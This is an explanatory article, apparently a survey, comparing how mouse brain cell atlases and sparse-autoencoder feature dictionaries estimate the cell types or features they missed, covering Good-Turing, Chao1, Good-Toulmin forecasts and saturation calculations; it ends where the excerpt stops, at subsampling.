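# How brain cell censuses and sparse-autoencoder dictionaries measure what they have missed

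## What a cell census and a feature dictionary list, and what each can leave out

A brain cell atlas is an inventory of the kinds of cell in a brain. Biologists build one by measuring which genes are active in each of several million cells and grouping the cells whose measurements look alike. A sparse-autoencoder dictionary is an inventory of the internal activity of an artificial neural network, usually a language model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks compute, record a very large number of snapshots of that activity. They then train a small second network to rebuild each snapshot from a few recurring parts, and the full list of these parts is the dictionary.

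Cell censuses and feature dictionaries are both made from samples, and both are incomplete. Nobody knows how many cell types a mouse brain contains or how many distinct properties a language model represents, so nobody can check either list against a complete one. Because the two fields make their lists differently, they also estimate what is missing in different ways. Atlas builders estimate the chance that they missed a rare cell type, while interpretability researchers usually report how much of the recorded activity their dictionary does not reproduce.

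### From tissue to cell types

Two atlases of the whole mouse brain appeared on the same day in December 2023. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) was based on cell nuclei, while *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) was based almost entirely on whole cells.

To begin their census, Langlieb and colleagues cut tissue from 92 anatomical locations in the frozen brains of 55 mice, then broke it up with a mild detergent and repeated pipetting to free the nuclei. Whole cells need gentler separation, typically with an enzyme such as papain that digests the tissue around them. Living cells react to this treatment by switching on stress genes, which then show up in the data as if they had been active in the animal. *A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts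 for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics* describes a protocol that adds drugs during digestion to block this response.

The next step is to measure gene expression. A commercial kit labels the RNA from each cell or nucleus with its own barcode, so that a machine can sequence all the RNA together and a computer can then sort the results by cell or nucleus. This produces a table with one row per cell, one column per gene, and a count of RNA molecules in each box. The median nucleus in the Langlieb atlas yielded 4,884 molecules.

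Censuses discard many rows as junk. Langlieb and colleagues removed nuclei with fewer than 500 molecules, nuclei with too much mitochondrial RNA, and doublets, which are pairs of nuclei sharing one barcode, identifiable by marker genes of two unrelated cell classes. Yao and colleagues profiled about 7.0 million cells, roughly 5% of a mouse brain, and kept about 4.0 million.

Then the clustering. Langlieb and colleagues ran the same loop thousands of times:

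1. Pick the informative genes. If a gene makes up a fraction p of all the molecules counted, a nucleus with n molecules should show it with probability 1 − e^(−np). A gene that turns up in clearly fewer nuclei than this is probably concentrated in some of them, so it helps to tell them apart.
2. Link each nucleus to the 50 others with the most similar expression, and weight each link by how many neighbours the two nuclei share.
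3. Split the resulting graph into densely connected groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for the purpose.
4. Take each group separately and start again, choosing the genes afresh.

The loop stops when a further split would produce groups distinguished by fewer than three marker genes in either direction. In each round, the procedure also discards groups smaller than √N, where N is the number of cells being clustered, so a group of 900 cells would be discarded in a round of one million. The procedure can find a rare type that small only if its cells first stay inside a larger group and then separate in a later, smaller round. At the end, the team also removed clusters with fewer than 15 nuclei.

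This left 4,388,420 nuclei in 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. Yao and colleagues used their own software and found 5,322 "clusters or types", which they grouped into 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. In practice, a cell type in this literature is a cluster, meaning a group that the procedure separated and nobody later rejected as noise. Counting one level higher in the Yao hierarchy would give 1,201 types for the same cells.

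### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation. The individual numbers in that vector, the values of single neurons, are poor units of analysis because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small model made by the AI company Anthropic and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They argue that directions in the space of activations, each a mixture of neurons, are better units.

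Researchers expect to find more of these directions than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, so further features have to overlap, and a readout of one then picks up some of the others. The overlap does little harm if each feature is absent from nearly every token. In the smallest case the paper describes, two features share a single dimension, and one raises the value in that dimension while the other lowers it. A readout that keeps only positive values then recovers the first feature exactly, except on the rare token where both are present. As the features become rarer, the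 unexplained share of their variance shrinks towards zero, whereas the best purely linear readout always leaves at least half unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions without naming them in advance. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages of text, took the activations of 250 tokens from each, and so collected 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers. They used about 8 billion of them for training. The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of values z, one for each latent, where a latent is an entry in the dictionary:

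z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

The decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation:

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices, a and b are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is one direction, and together the columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over the collected activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

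The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the latent values and multiplies their sum by a coefficient λ, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The columns of D have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could reduce the second term by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents this way. Some latents stopped responding to anything during training, and the team periodically reset these dead latents to point at activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Later designs mostly differ in how they enforce sparsity. Shi and colleagues describe a TopK version, which keeps only the k largest values on each token, and a JumpReLU version, which learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their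 activations. The average number of latents active per token is called L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same kind of encoder and decoder and the same two-part loss, except that its encoder does not subtract b first.

One entry in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues is a latent that responds mostly to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and no single neuron had a similar function.

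The loss has no term for finding the network's own features. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats reconstruction and the recovery of true features as separate endpoints. The missing term also makes the size of a dictionary a poor guide to the number of features. Researchers choose the size before training, and some latents end up dead. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive.

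### Missing kinds and unexplained amount

How much a list missed can mean how many kinds are absent from it (cell types with no cluster, or features with no latent). It can also mean how much of the material the list fails to account for, measured in cells or in the variance of activations. The two amounts can be very different.

In a hypothetical brain region with 100 cell types, ten common types each make up 9.9% of the cells, and the other ninety share the remaining 1%. A list of just the ten common types covers 99% of the cells but misses 90% of the types.

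The same numbers can describe a network layer with 100 features at right angles to one another, each adding one unit to the activation when present. Ten of them occur on 9.9% of tokens each and ninety on about 0.011% each, all independently. A dictionary that reproduces the ten common features perfectly and has no latent for the rest leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained. A dictionary with a latent for every feature leaves more unexplained, about 10%, if each latent's value is 0.7 where the true value is 1. Such underestimates happen in practice, because the penalty on latent values in the original recipe shrinks them even when the directions are right.

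Real cell counts are nearly as lopsided as the invented ones. French, Suresh and Gillis (2025), in *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, found that the ten largest clusters hold 28.9% of the cells in the Yao atlas and 52.4% of the nuclei in the Langlieb atlas. A list of only those ten Langlieb clusters would cover half the nuclei but include only about 0.2% of the clusters. Cluster sizes in that atlas range from 15 to 552,018 nuclei.

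The percentage of cells discarded during processing also doesn't show how many types were lost. Yao and colleagues set aside about three million of their seven million profiles, but they may not have lost any types, provided that every type still had enough good cells. The √N rule in the Langlieb procedure removed only 100,280 of 5.9 million cells, but it removed them because they were in small groups. At the minimum size of 15, that many cells could have formed more than 6,600 clusters, which is more than the whole atlas contains. The true number of types lost is presumably a small fraction of this, since stray groups are often artefacts.

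### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Interpretability researchers use the astronomical term "dark matter" for both kinds of gap in their dictionaries. In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic used it in *Circuits Updates* (2024) for missing kinds, meaning features too rare for a dictionary to resolve. He thought these might be the vast majority of features, judging by how much obscure local detail the company's Claude model can provide. He had in mind the older, broader astronomical meaning of matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence shows.

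*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance in activations, which it splits into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it cannot. This sense overlaps with Olah's, because a feature without a latent usually adds to the error on the tokens where it occurs, but the amount of dark matter can differ greatly between the two. In the invented layer above, the ninety unlisted features make up 90% of the features but only about 1% of the variance.

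Even the unexplained amount has more than one measure. Shi and colleagues found the label applied both to the share of influence in a traced computation that passes through reconstruction errors and to the share of prompts for which researchers judged the resulting explanation satisfying (about a quarter of those tried, in one case). The second measure counts successes, so readers have to infer the unexplained share. The two shares have different denominators, and nobody can convert one into the other.

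### One label per cell, many features per activation

A cell belongs to one type. The shares of all the types therefore add up to 100%, and any given cell either belongs to a type on the list or does not. An activation has no single label. For any dictionary, good or bad, it satisfies

x = x̂ + e = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary and e is the reconstruction error, simply x − x̂. A token can be partly accounted for, with a dozen latents active and a sizeable e left over. Several latents can also share one concept. On the Arabic prefix "al-" the latent described above stays silent, and another latent specific to Arabic script is active in its place.

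The error gives interpretability researchers something that atlas builders lack. A cell that nobody sampled leaves no trace in the data, so its type has to be inferred from the cells that did turn up. The error is a vector that researchers can compute for every token, store, measure and put back. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend putting it back when someone edits a latent to see what changes in the model's behaviour. If z′ is the edited list of latent values, the edited activation should be

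x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

which leaves e untouched. Feeding the model Dz′ + b instead would delete e at the same moment, and the experimenter could not separate the effect of the edit from the damage done by imperfect reconstruction.

The error vector e is hard to interpret because it adds missing features, underestimated latent activations and noise together in one unlabelled vector. Researchers can also compute it only for text they have run through the model. A feature that never occurs in that text contributes nothing to any error vector, so the error vectors can't reveal it, just as a biologist's sample can't reveal a rare cell type if it contains no cells of that type.

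## Estimating unseen types from the ones seen once or twice

The types a sample contains are the only evidence about the types it missed, and the most informative are those it nearly missed. A cell type with thousands of cells in a sample would have turned up in almost any sample of that size, so its count is very little help in working out what is absent. But a type with a single cell could easily have been missed, and if a sample contains many such types, it probably missed others.

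Ecologists call this the unseen-species problem. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) describes its origin. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, where he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years.

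Corbet could also end a return trip after catching one butterfly. The chance that it belongs to a new species is the missing mass, and coverage is one minus that chance. If he kept collecting forever, he would eventually find every species, and the total number of species is the richness. Eriksson (2026) warns in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* that people sometimes confuse what a collector will discover with what a collector could.

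In the usual notation, n is the number of individuals drawn at random, f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, f₂ is the number seen exactly twice, and so on. In an invented sample of 10,000 cells containing 200 types, f₁ = 20, f₂ = 10, f₃ = 4 and f₄ = 2. The other 164 types average about 60 cells each.

### The chance that the next cell is new

I. J. Good published the standard estimate of missing mass in 1953, from codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one individual at a time:

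1. Take one cell out of the sample and check whether any of the other 9,999 share its type.
2. If none do, the cell would have been a discovery for someone who had drawn only those 9,999. This happens exactly when the cell is the only one of its type.
3. Do the same for every cell in turn. The cell is a discovery f₁ times out of n.

The order of random draws doesn't matter, so each trial is equivalent to drawing 9,999 cells and then one more. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore f₁/n. In the example it is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, so estimated coverage is 99.8%.

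Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average squared error of this estimate is at most 5/(n − 2), and they credit the statistician Herbert Robbins with a sharper bound of 1/n. For 10,000 cells, Robbins's bound limits the typical error to one percentage point, however many types there are and however uneven their sizes. That limit is large compared with an estimate of 0.2%, but it has to hold for even the worst possible population. If the counts follow Poisson distributions, the typical error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.06 of a percentage point here.

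Good's full method also estimates each type's share of the population. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) proved in *Besting Good–Turing* that the excess error of these estimates shrinks more slowly than necessary as the sample grows, so the method is not the best way to estimate the shares. Their result applies to the whole list of shares, not to the total missing mass.

### At least twenty missing types

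Leaving out one cell at a time also gives the combined share of the types seen once. If the cell left out belongs to a type with two cells, that type appears once in the remaining sample. This is true of 2f₂ = 20 of the 10,000 cells, so the types seen once make up about 0.2% of the population, or 0.01% each on average.

The unseen types together make up 0.2%. On average they are no more common than the types seen once, so they average 0.01% or less, and it takes at least 20 of them to reach 0.2%. In symbols, the number of unseen types is at least

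(f₁/n) ÷ (2f₂/(n f₁)) = f₁²/(2f₂)

Anne Chao published this bound in 1984, and adding it to the number of observed types gives the Chao1 estimate of richness. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) gives the exact version, which multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n. This makes no practical difference for 10,000 cells. The estimate for the example is 220 types or more, so a list that covers 99.8% of cells is probably missing at least one type in eleven.

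The bound is exact only if the rare types are all equally common. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (Daley and Smith, 2016) describes two populations whose samples are both expected to contain 1,000 types seen once and 500 seen twice. One population has 2,718 equally common types, of which the sample misses 1,000. The other has 4,000 types whose abundances follow an exponential distribution, and the sample misses 2,000. Dividing these counts by fifty gives the f₁ = 20 and f₂ = 10 of the example, which therefore fit 20 or 40 missing types equally well.

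Real populations can be far more uneven. Daley and Smith also report a blood sample from an 11-year-old girl with 992,830 immune-cell receptor sequences. It contained 705,621 distinct receptors, of which 603,776 appeared once and 73,628 twice. The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass is 61%, and the Chao1 lower bound on the number of unseen receptors is about 2.5 million. Daley and Smith warn that Chao1 severely underestimates very uneven populations, so the true number may be much higher.

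Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested Chao1 on nine kinds of artificial population, each with 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. It was among the most accurate methods when the species were about equally common, but its estimates were well below the true number when many species were rare or when the sample held only 1% to 5% of the population. In one kind of population, its estimates were too high once the sample exceeded 40%, probably because draws from a finite population are no longer close to independent when the sample is that large.

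The bound can also rise as data come in. Laydon, Melamed and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of HTLV-1 Clonality and TCR Diversity*, tested five common estimators on viral, immune-cell and microbial data, and found that the estimates kept growing with sample size wherever the curve of new discoveries had not levelled off. Researchers who use Chao1 accept this because, according to *Saved in translation*, a study of lost medieval literature, they prefer a reliable lower bound to an inaccurate point estimate.

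### Why there is no upper bound

Suppose that the true population has 220 types, and that new types together replace one cell in every million. The probability that a sample of 10,000 cells contains none of the new types is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%, whether there are ten new types or ten billion.

In 99 samples out of 100, nobody could tell the changed population from the original, so any upper limit on richness calculated from the sample could be wrong by any amount. We can still estimate coverage accurately from a sample, because the new types add at most a millionth to the missing mass.

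Daley and Smith reach the same conclusion from the counts themselves. A finite list of counts (f₁, f₂ and so on) fixes only a limited number of facts about how abundant the types are, and infinitely many distributions fit those facts. The counts therefore set a lower bound on the number of unseen types but no upper bound. Chao1 is the simplest version of that lower bound.

An upper limit on the number of types needs an assumption from outside the data. Orlitsky and colleagues note that statisticians commonly assume that every type makes up at least some known share of the population. Biology supplies one such minimum, since a type needs at least one cell. According to Yao and colleagues, a mouse brain has about 140 million cells, so it can have at most that many cell types, but this limit is too high to be useful.

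### How far ahead a forecast can go

Corbet's own question has a better answer, because a very rare type is unlikely to turn up on the next trip anyway. Good and George Toulmin published the formula in 1956. Suppose that a type is expected λ times in the first sample, and that the next sample is t times as large. The first sample misses the type with probability e^(−λ), and the next one then catches it with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). As a series, the second probability is

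tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …

After multiplication by e^(−λ), the terms are t times the probability of seeing the type exactly once, minus t² times the probability of seeing it twice, and so on. Summing over all types turns these probabilities into the expected values of f₁, f₂ and f₃, so the forecast number of new types is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

For Corbet, t was 1 and the sum 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … came to 75 species. For another 5,000 cells in the example, t is 0.5 and the sum is 10 − 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.1, or about 8 new types.

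Orlitsky and colleagues explain that the forecast is nearly unbiased for t up to 1, though it can already be noisy at t = 1. There, each of the 164 more common types in the example adds one to the forecast if its cell count is odd and subtracts one if it is even. These contributions cancel only on average and leave a random error of about 13 types, which is more than the first four terms' total of 12. The formula fails beyond t = 1. At t = 2, a single type with 60 cells contributes −2⁶⁰, or about minus a billion billion.

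Orlitsky and colleagues fix this by smoothing. Cutting the series off at a fixed term leaves an error that tends to switch sign as the cut-off moves, so they average over many random cut-offs. This gives later terms progressively less weight. They prove that the smoothed forecasts work for t up to a multiple of log n, and that no method can work beyond that range for every possible population.

This guarantee is weak for a list of cell types because it measures the error against tn, the number of new types there would be if every further cell were of a different new type. With 10,000 cells and t = 2, it allows an error on the order of 2,000 types, ten times the number on the list. Actual errors can be much smaller. Schmitz and Rahmann found smoothed forecasts accurate on many of their artificial populations, but on one very uneven kind of population the method often failed to produce an answer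 when the sample contained less than 30% of the population.

Forecasting further ahead requires an assumption about the rarest types, usually a power law, under which each tenfold increase in sample size multiplies the number of observed types by the same factor. Eriksson recommends a simple version, in which the number of new types is the number of observed types times ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α is f₁ divided by the number of observed types (0.1 in the example). The table compares this forecast with the results expected from Daley and Smith's two populations, scaled to the example. All three are compatible with the example's f₁ and f₂.

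| Further cells | New types if the rare types are equally common | New types if their abundances are exponentially distributed | New types under a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 90,000 | 20 | 33 | 52 |
| 990,000 | 20 | 39 | 117 |
| No limit | 20 | 40 | No limit |

The choice of assumption about the rare types barely affects the estimate up to a doubling of the sample, but determines it beyond that. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, still argue for making an explicit assumption, because methods designed for the worst possible population can perform badly on real ones.

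### How much depends on a few cells

With only 20 singletons, chance can change the Chao1 bound considerably. A sample with 25 singletons and 7 types seen twice would give a bound of 45 missing types, while one with 16 singletons and 13 types seen twice would give 10. Both pairs of counts are well within chance variation. "At least 20" is therefore an estimate of a lower bound, and the true number of missing types could be below 20. Estimated coverage would vary much less across these samples, from 99.75% to 99.84%.

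Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, propose a measure of this fragility. In its simplest form, it is the number of singletons divided by the number of observed types, which is 0.1 in the example. In their own illustration, they ask a language model one question 15 times and sort the answers by meaning into six groups, three of which contain a single answer. Fragility is 3/6, or 0.5. The estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%, and one singleton more or fewer changes that estimate by about seven percentage points.

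Their correction moves the estimated missing mass towards 50%, and moves it further when fragility is high. Here it raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%, while the true value, which they had set, is 21%. Across 360 experiments, the correction helped most on small samples dominated by singletons, but for missing mass in artificial populations it did about as well as plain Good-Turing overall. In the 10,000-cell example, it would raise the estimated missing mass from 0.20% to 0.21%.

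Labeling errors can distort the estimate more than chance does. In microbial surveys, where biologists identify species from DNA sequences, a misread sequence looks like a new species seen once. Chiu and Chao cite evidence that, as a result, singletons can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. Chao1 squares the number of singletons, so if half of the 20 singletons in the example were errors, removing them would lower the bound from 20 missing types to 5.

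Chiu and Chao's remedy is to ignore the observed f₁ and estimate it from the next three counts. For large samples their formula comes to about

4f₂²/(3f₃) − f₂f₃/(2f₄)

The example gives an expected f₁ of 23, close to the observed 20, so there is no sign of false singletons. An observed f₁ of 60 would have been suspicious.

### What happens when the types are clusters

These estimates assume that individuals are independent draws from one population, that each belongs to one of a fixed set of types, and that the labels are correct. Activations have no single label, so researchers have to set the problem up differently to apply recapture methods to dictionaries. Each assumption is questionable even for a cell atlas.

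Atlas builders sample cells in batches rather than independently from the whole brain. Yao and colleagues prepared 781 batches from dissected pieces of tissue, with about 9,000 cells per batch, and cells of the same type often sit close together. Eriksson gives an extreme case in which all the animals live in one cave, so a collector finds either every species or none. A cell type confined to a tiny region might likewise contribute thirty cells if a dissection includes the region and none if it doesn't. A census can miss many such types without recording any singletons. Eriksson shows that the Good-Toulmin forecast tolerates dependence within batches if each batch can contain only a few types, but a piece of brain tissue can contain many.

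The types can also change as the sample grows, unlike butterfly species, which stay the same however many specimens a collector catches. Given more cells, a clustering procedure may split one cluster into two, so the list of types grows even though no cell of an unseen type has turned up.

The most serious problem is that clustering removes the singletons. The Langlieb atlas has no cluster below 15 nuclei, and French and colleagues put the smallest in the Yao atlas at 9 cells, so f₁ = f₂ = 0 in both. The Good-Turing formula then gives a missing mass of zero, which means full coverage. Chao1 becomes 0/0. Its version for samples with no types seen twice adds f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which is zero, so it estimates that no types are missing. Vipulanandan and colleagues' correction doesn't help, because it leaves an estimate of zero unchanged. Chiu and Chao's remedy depends on f₂, f₃ and f₄, which are also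 zero.

The cluster sizes suggest that these formulas would wrongly show the atlas to be complete, and microbiome researchers have measured the same effect in their own data. In *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines*, Kleine Bardenhorst, Vital and colleagues (2022) processed three sets of samples with software that by default discards any sequence found only once in a sample. Estimated coverage was almost complete, Chao1 was nearly identical to the number of observed sequence types, and the discovery curves levelled off early. They then let the software pool information across samples, which recovered many singletons. In one dataset, the average number of singletons per sample rose from 1 to 251 and the number of observed types from 256 to 820. The curves no longer came close to levelling off in any of the three datasets.

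Researchers choose the minimum cluster size in an atlas. The *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* sets it at 4 cells. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* uses software from the same family but sets it at 100, because it was not meant to resolve very fine types.

Lowering the minimum to one cell would restore the singletons, but many of them would be false. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024) make this argument about microbial data in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*. They reject Chao1 when software has removed the singletons, and consider it highly questionable when the singletons remain, because a large proportion of them are artefacts. Similarly, a lone unusual cell in an atlas could be the only specimen of a rare type, a damaged cell, or a doublet. Atlas builders therefore use other calculations,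 such as the chance that a type of a given rarity would have supplied enough cells to form a cluster.

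## How atlas builders decide that they have sampled enough cells

Suppose a cell type makes up a fraction p of the cells in a tissue, and a clustering procedure needs at least k cells of that type to form a cluster. A random sample of n cells will contain np of them on average, but may contain fewer than k by chance. Atlas builders calculate the probability of getting at least k, both to plan a census and to argue afterwards that it was large enough. They can also test existing data by discarding some of the cells, clustering the rest again and checking whether the same clusters appear.

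### The chance of getting enough of every rare type

The chance that a sample of n cells contains exactly j of the type is

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cells out of n. Adding this up from j = 0 to j = k − 1 gives the chance of having too few cells, and one minus the total is q, the chance of having enough. If there are m types of the same rarity, the chance of having enough of every one is about q^m.

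Biologists often call this a negative binomial calculation, after the distribution of the number of draws needed to reach the k-th cell of a type. Reaching that cell within n draws is the same event as finding at least k in a sample of n, so both approaches give the same q.

Hafemeister's *How many cells do we need to sample* provides a web calculator for this formula, built in Rahul Satija's laboratory at the New York Genome Center. In its default example, ten rare types each make up 2% of the cells, and the goal is a 95% chance of sampling at least five cells of every type. The calculator gives 619 cells, though the formula itself gives 624. About 450 cells would be enough if there were only one such type. Ten types require more because the sample could fall short on any of them, so the chance of getting five cells has to be about 99.5% for each type.

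Cell types in real tissues differ in frequency, but *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* (Baran-Gale, Chandra and Kirschner, 2017) explains that biologists can still use a single p, the frequency of the rarest type, because more common types are at least as likely to supply enough cells. Treating every type as if it were the rarest therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of sampling enough cells of every type. In the paper's example, a tissue has about ten types and the rarest makes up 3% of the cells, so sampling about 2,200 cells gives a 90% chance of getting at least 50 of each type.

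The formula q^m also treats the types as independent, which is not quite right, because each cell of one type takes a place in the sample that another type could have had. *SCOPIT* (Davis, Gao and Navin, 2019) uses the exact multinomial distribution instead. When Davis, Gao and Navin compared the two methods, assuming independence gave a required number of cells that was too low by at most one. The choice of tool therefore matters far less than the values of m, p and k, which the user has to supply.

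SCOPIT has a prospective mode for planning an experiment and a retrospective mode for judging a finished one. The retrospective mode uses the observed frequencies of the cell types to calculate how many cells a repeat would need to find the same types again. In one study, researchers had sequenced 84 cells from a breast tumour and found two main populations. Davis and colleagues calculated that 19 cells would have given a 95% chance of finding both.

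### Ten rare types in the cerebellum

In *A transcriptomic atlas of mouse cerebellar cortex comprehensively defines cell types*, Kozareva, Martin and colleagues (2021) applied the Satija laboratory's approach to 611,034 nuclei, which they had grouped into 46 clusters. Rare types are a particular concern in the cerebellum because a large majority of its neurons are granule cells. The team assumed that there were at most ten very rare types, each making up 0.15% of the nuclei, and required 70 nuclei from each. They estimated a more than 90% chance of meeting this requirement and took this as a sign that they had captured most of the variation in gene expression in the cerebellum.

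With those inputs the chance is practically 100%, because a type at 0.15% would supply 917 nuclei on average, give or take about 30, far more than the 70 needed. About 60,000 nuclei would have been enough for a 90% chance. All 611,034 give the same 90% chance for types ten times rarer, at about 0.015%. Kozareva and colleagues could have made a much stronger claim about rare types than they did. Their claim about most of the variation also requires that types below 0.015% contribute little of it.

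### Nineteen rare types in the whole brain

Langlieb and colleagues report that their census of the whole mouse brain reached "an estimated 90% saturation of cell type discovery". They calculated this with SCOPIT, using only the clusters that they had located in the brain. To locate them, they laid thin brain slices on arrays of tiny beads that record which genes are active at each position, and matched the patterns to their clusters. They located, or "mapped", 1,937 of the 4,998 clusters this way. Their calculation can be reproduced in five steps:

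1. The mapped dataset contains 4,210,212 nuclei, and each of the rarest types in it has 101. This gives a frequency p of 101/4,210,212, or 0.0024%.
2. The team assumed 19 types of this rarity and required at least 81 nuclei from each, which is 80% of 101.
3. They applied the result to the full dataset of 4,388,420 nuclei. At the same frequency, a type would supply 105 of these on average, give or take about 10.
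4. The chance that one type supplies at least 81 is then about 0.994.
5. The chance that all 19 do so is 0.994^19, or about 0.89, which is close to the published 90%.

The 90% therefore means that if someone drew another 4.4 million nuclei from the same population, they would have about a 90% chance of getting at least 81 from every one of those 19 types. It does not mean that the atlas contains 90% of all cell types, so it would be wrong to divide 4,998 by 0.9 and conclude that about 555 types are missing.

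Falling short in this calculation is also much less serious than missing a type. In the usual failure, one type would have 78 or 79 nuclei instead of 81, and the team kept clusters with as few as 15. The chance that any of the 19 types would supply fewer than 15 nuclei is negligible.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as the table shows.

| Inputs | Chance that every type supplies enough nuclei |
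|---|---|
| As published: 19 types, 105 nuclei expected, 81 required | 89% |
| 100 types instead of 19 | 54% |
| 50 nuclei required instead of 81 | Over 99.9% |
| 101 nuclei required instead of 81 | Under 0.1% |
| 101 nuclei expected instead of 105 | 71% |

The last row is arguably the better version of the published calculation. The full dataset has 178,208 more nuclei than the mapped one, but they come from unmapped clusters, so each of the 19 types still has 101 nuclei. Dividing 101 by the mapped total and multiplying by the full total adds four unobserved nuclei to each type's count, which raises the result from 71% to 89%.

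The list also includes clusters rarer than the 19 types. Langlieb and colleagues only tried to map clusters with at least 100 nuclei, which explains why the rarest mapped types have 101. The 3,061 unmapped clusters average about 58 nuclei each. French and colleagues found a median of 95 nuclei in clusters with a clear counterpart in the Yao atlas and 70 in the others. More than half of the clusters are therefore rarer than the rarest type in the calculation. If the census were repeated, a cluster of 15 nuclei would have only about an even chance of reaching 15 again.

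### Is the calculation circular?

Both teams took their value of p from types they had already found. Kozareva and colleagues write that they based the 0.15% on the two rarest types in their data, and the 101 nuclei in the whole-brain calculation are a count from the finished atlas. A type too rare to appear in the sample has no influence on p. If a larger census later found such a type, p would fall, and the original sample would look less adequate.

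The calculation is even more circular when p and n come from the same dataset. If p is a type's count divided by the sample size, the expected count in a repeat of the same size is just the original count, whatever the sample size. An atlas of 40,000 nuclei and an atlas of 40 million would both score 71% if each had 101 nuclei in each of its 19 rarest types and required 81 per type. A score calculated this way can't show whether a census was large enough. Davis and colleagues distinguish their retrospective calculation from methods that estimate the number of undiscovered types, such as Chao1.

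The calculation can still be defended, because it gives a valid detection limit wherever the frequency p came from. One can choose any frequency, whether or not a known type has it, and work out the chance that a type that rare would have supplied enough nuclei. For the Langlieb atlas, 0.0024% is about 3,400 of the roughly 140 million cells in a mouse brain. If the nuclei were a random sample of the brain, the atlas is unlikely to have missed a type with that many cells by chance alone.

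A type needs only 15 nuclei to be listed, rather than 81, so the limit for listing is lower still. For a 90% chance that 19 types all reach 15 nuclei, each needs an expected count of about 27, which is one nucleus in 165,000, or about 850 cells in a mouse brain. The limit is inversely proportional to sample size, so detecting types ten times rarer would take about 44 million nuclei.

This reply is right, but it supports a narrower claim than "90% saturation of cell type discovery". A detection limit shows how common a missed type could be, not how many types were missed. More than half of the atlas's clusters fall below the 0.0024% in the published calculation, which suggests that rare types are plentiful. Unless most of those small clusters are artefacts, there is little reason to think that types run out below 15 nuclei, the team's cutoff for keeping a cluster.

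The reliability of a detection limit also depends on the choice of k, the number of nuclei assumed to be enough to recognise a type. The cerebellum calculation used 70 and the whole-brain one used 81, but a group of that size still has to pass the clustering procedure's own tests. In the Langlieb procedure, a gene counted as one of the three required markers only if it appeared in fewer than 10% of the nuclei in one group and at a rate at least 20% higher in the other. Two types that differ in only two such genes would stay merged however many nuclei were sampled from each.

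Larger clusters did somewhat better when French and colleagues tested whether each cluster in one atlas could be used to tell apart the two most similar clusters in the other. Clusters with more than 100 cells passed 36.4% of the time and smaller ones 25.9%. Part of that gap may be statistical, since a significance test is easier to pass with more cells. Most clusters with more than 100 cells still failed, so having 81 cells does not guarantee that a type is easy to recognise.

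### Discarding cells and clustering again

Atlas builders can use subsampling to check whether they have enough cells without assuming how common a cell type is. If a random half of the cells produces the same clusters as the whole set, the other half added little, and more cells would presumably add little too.

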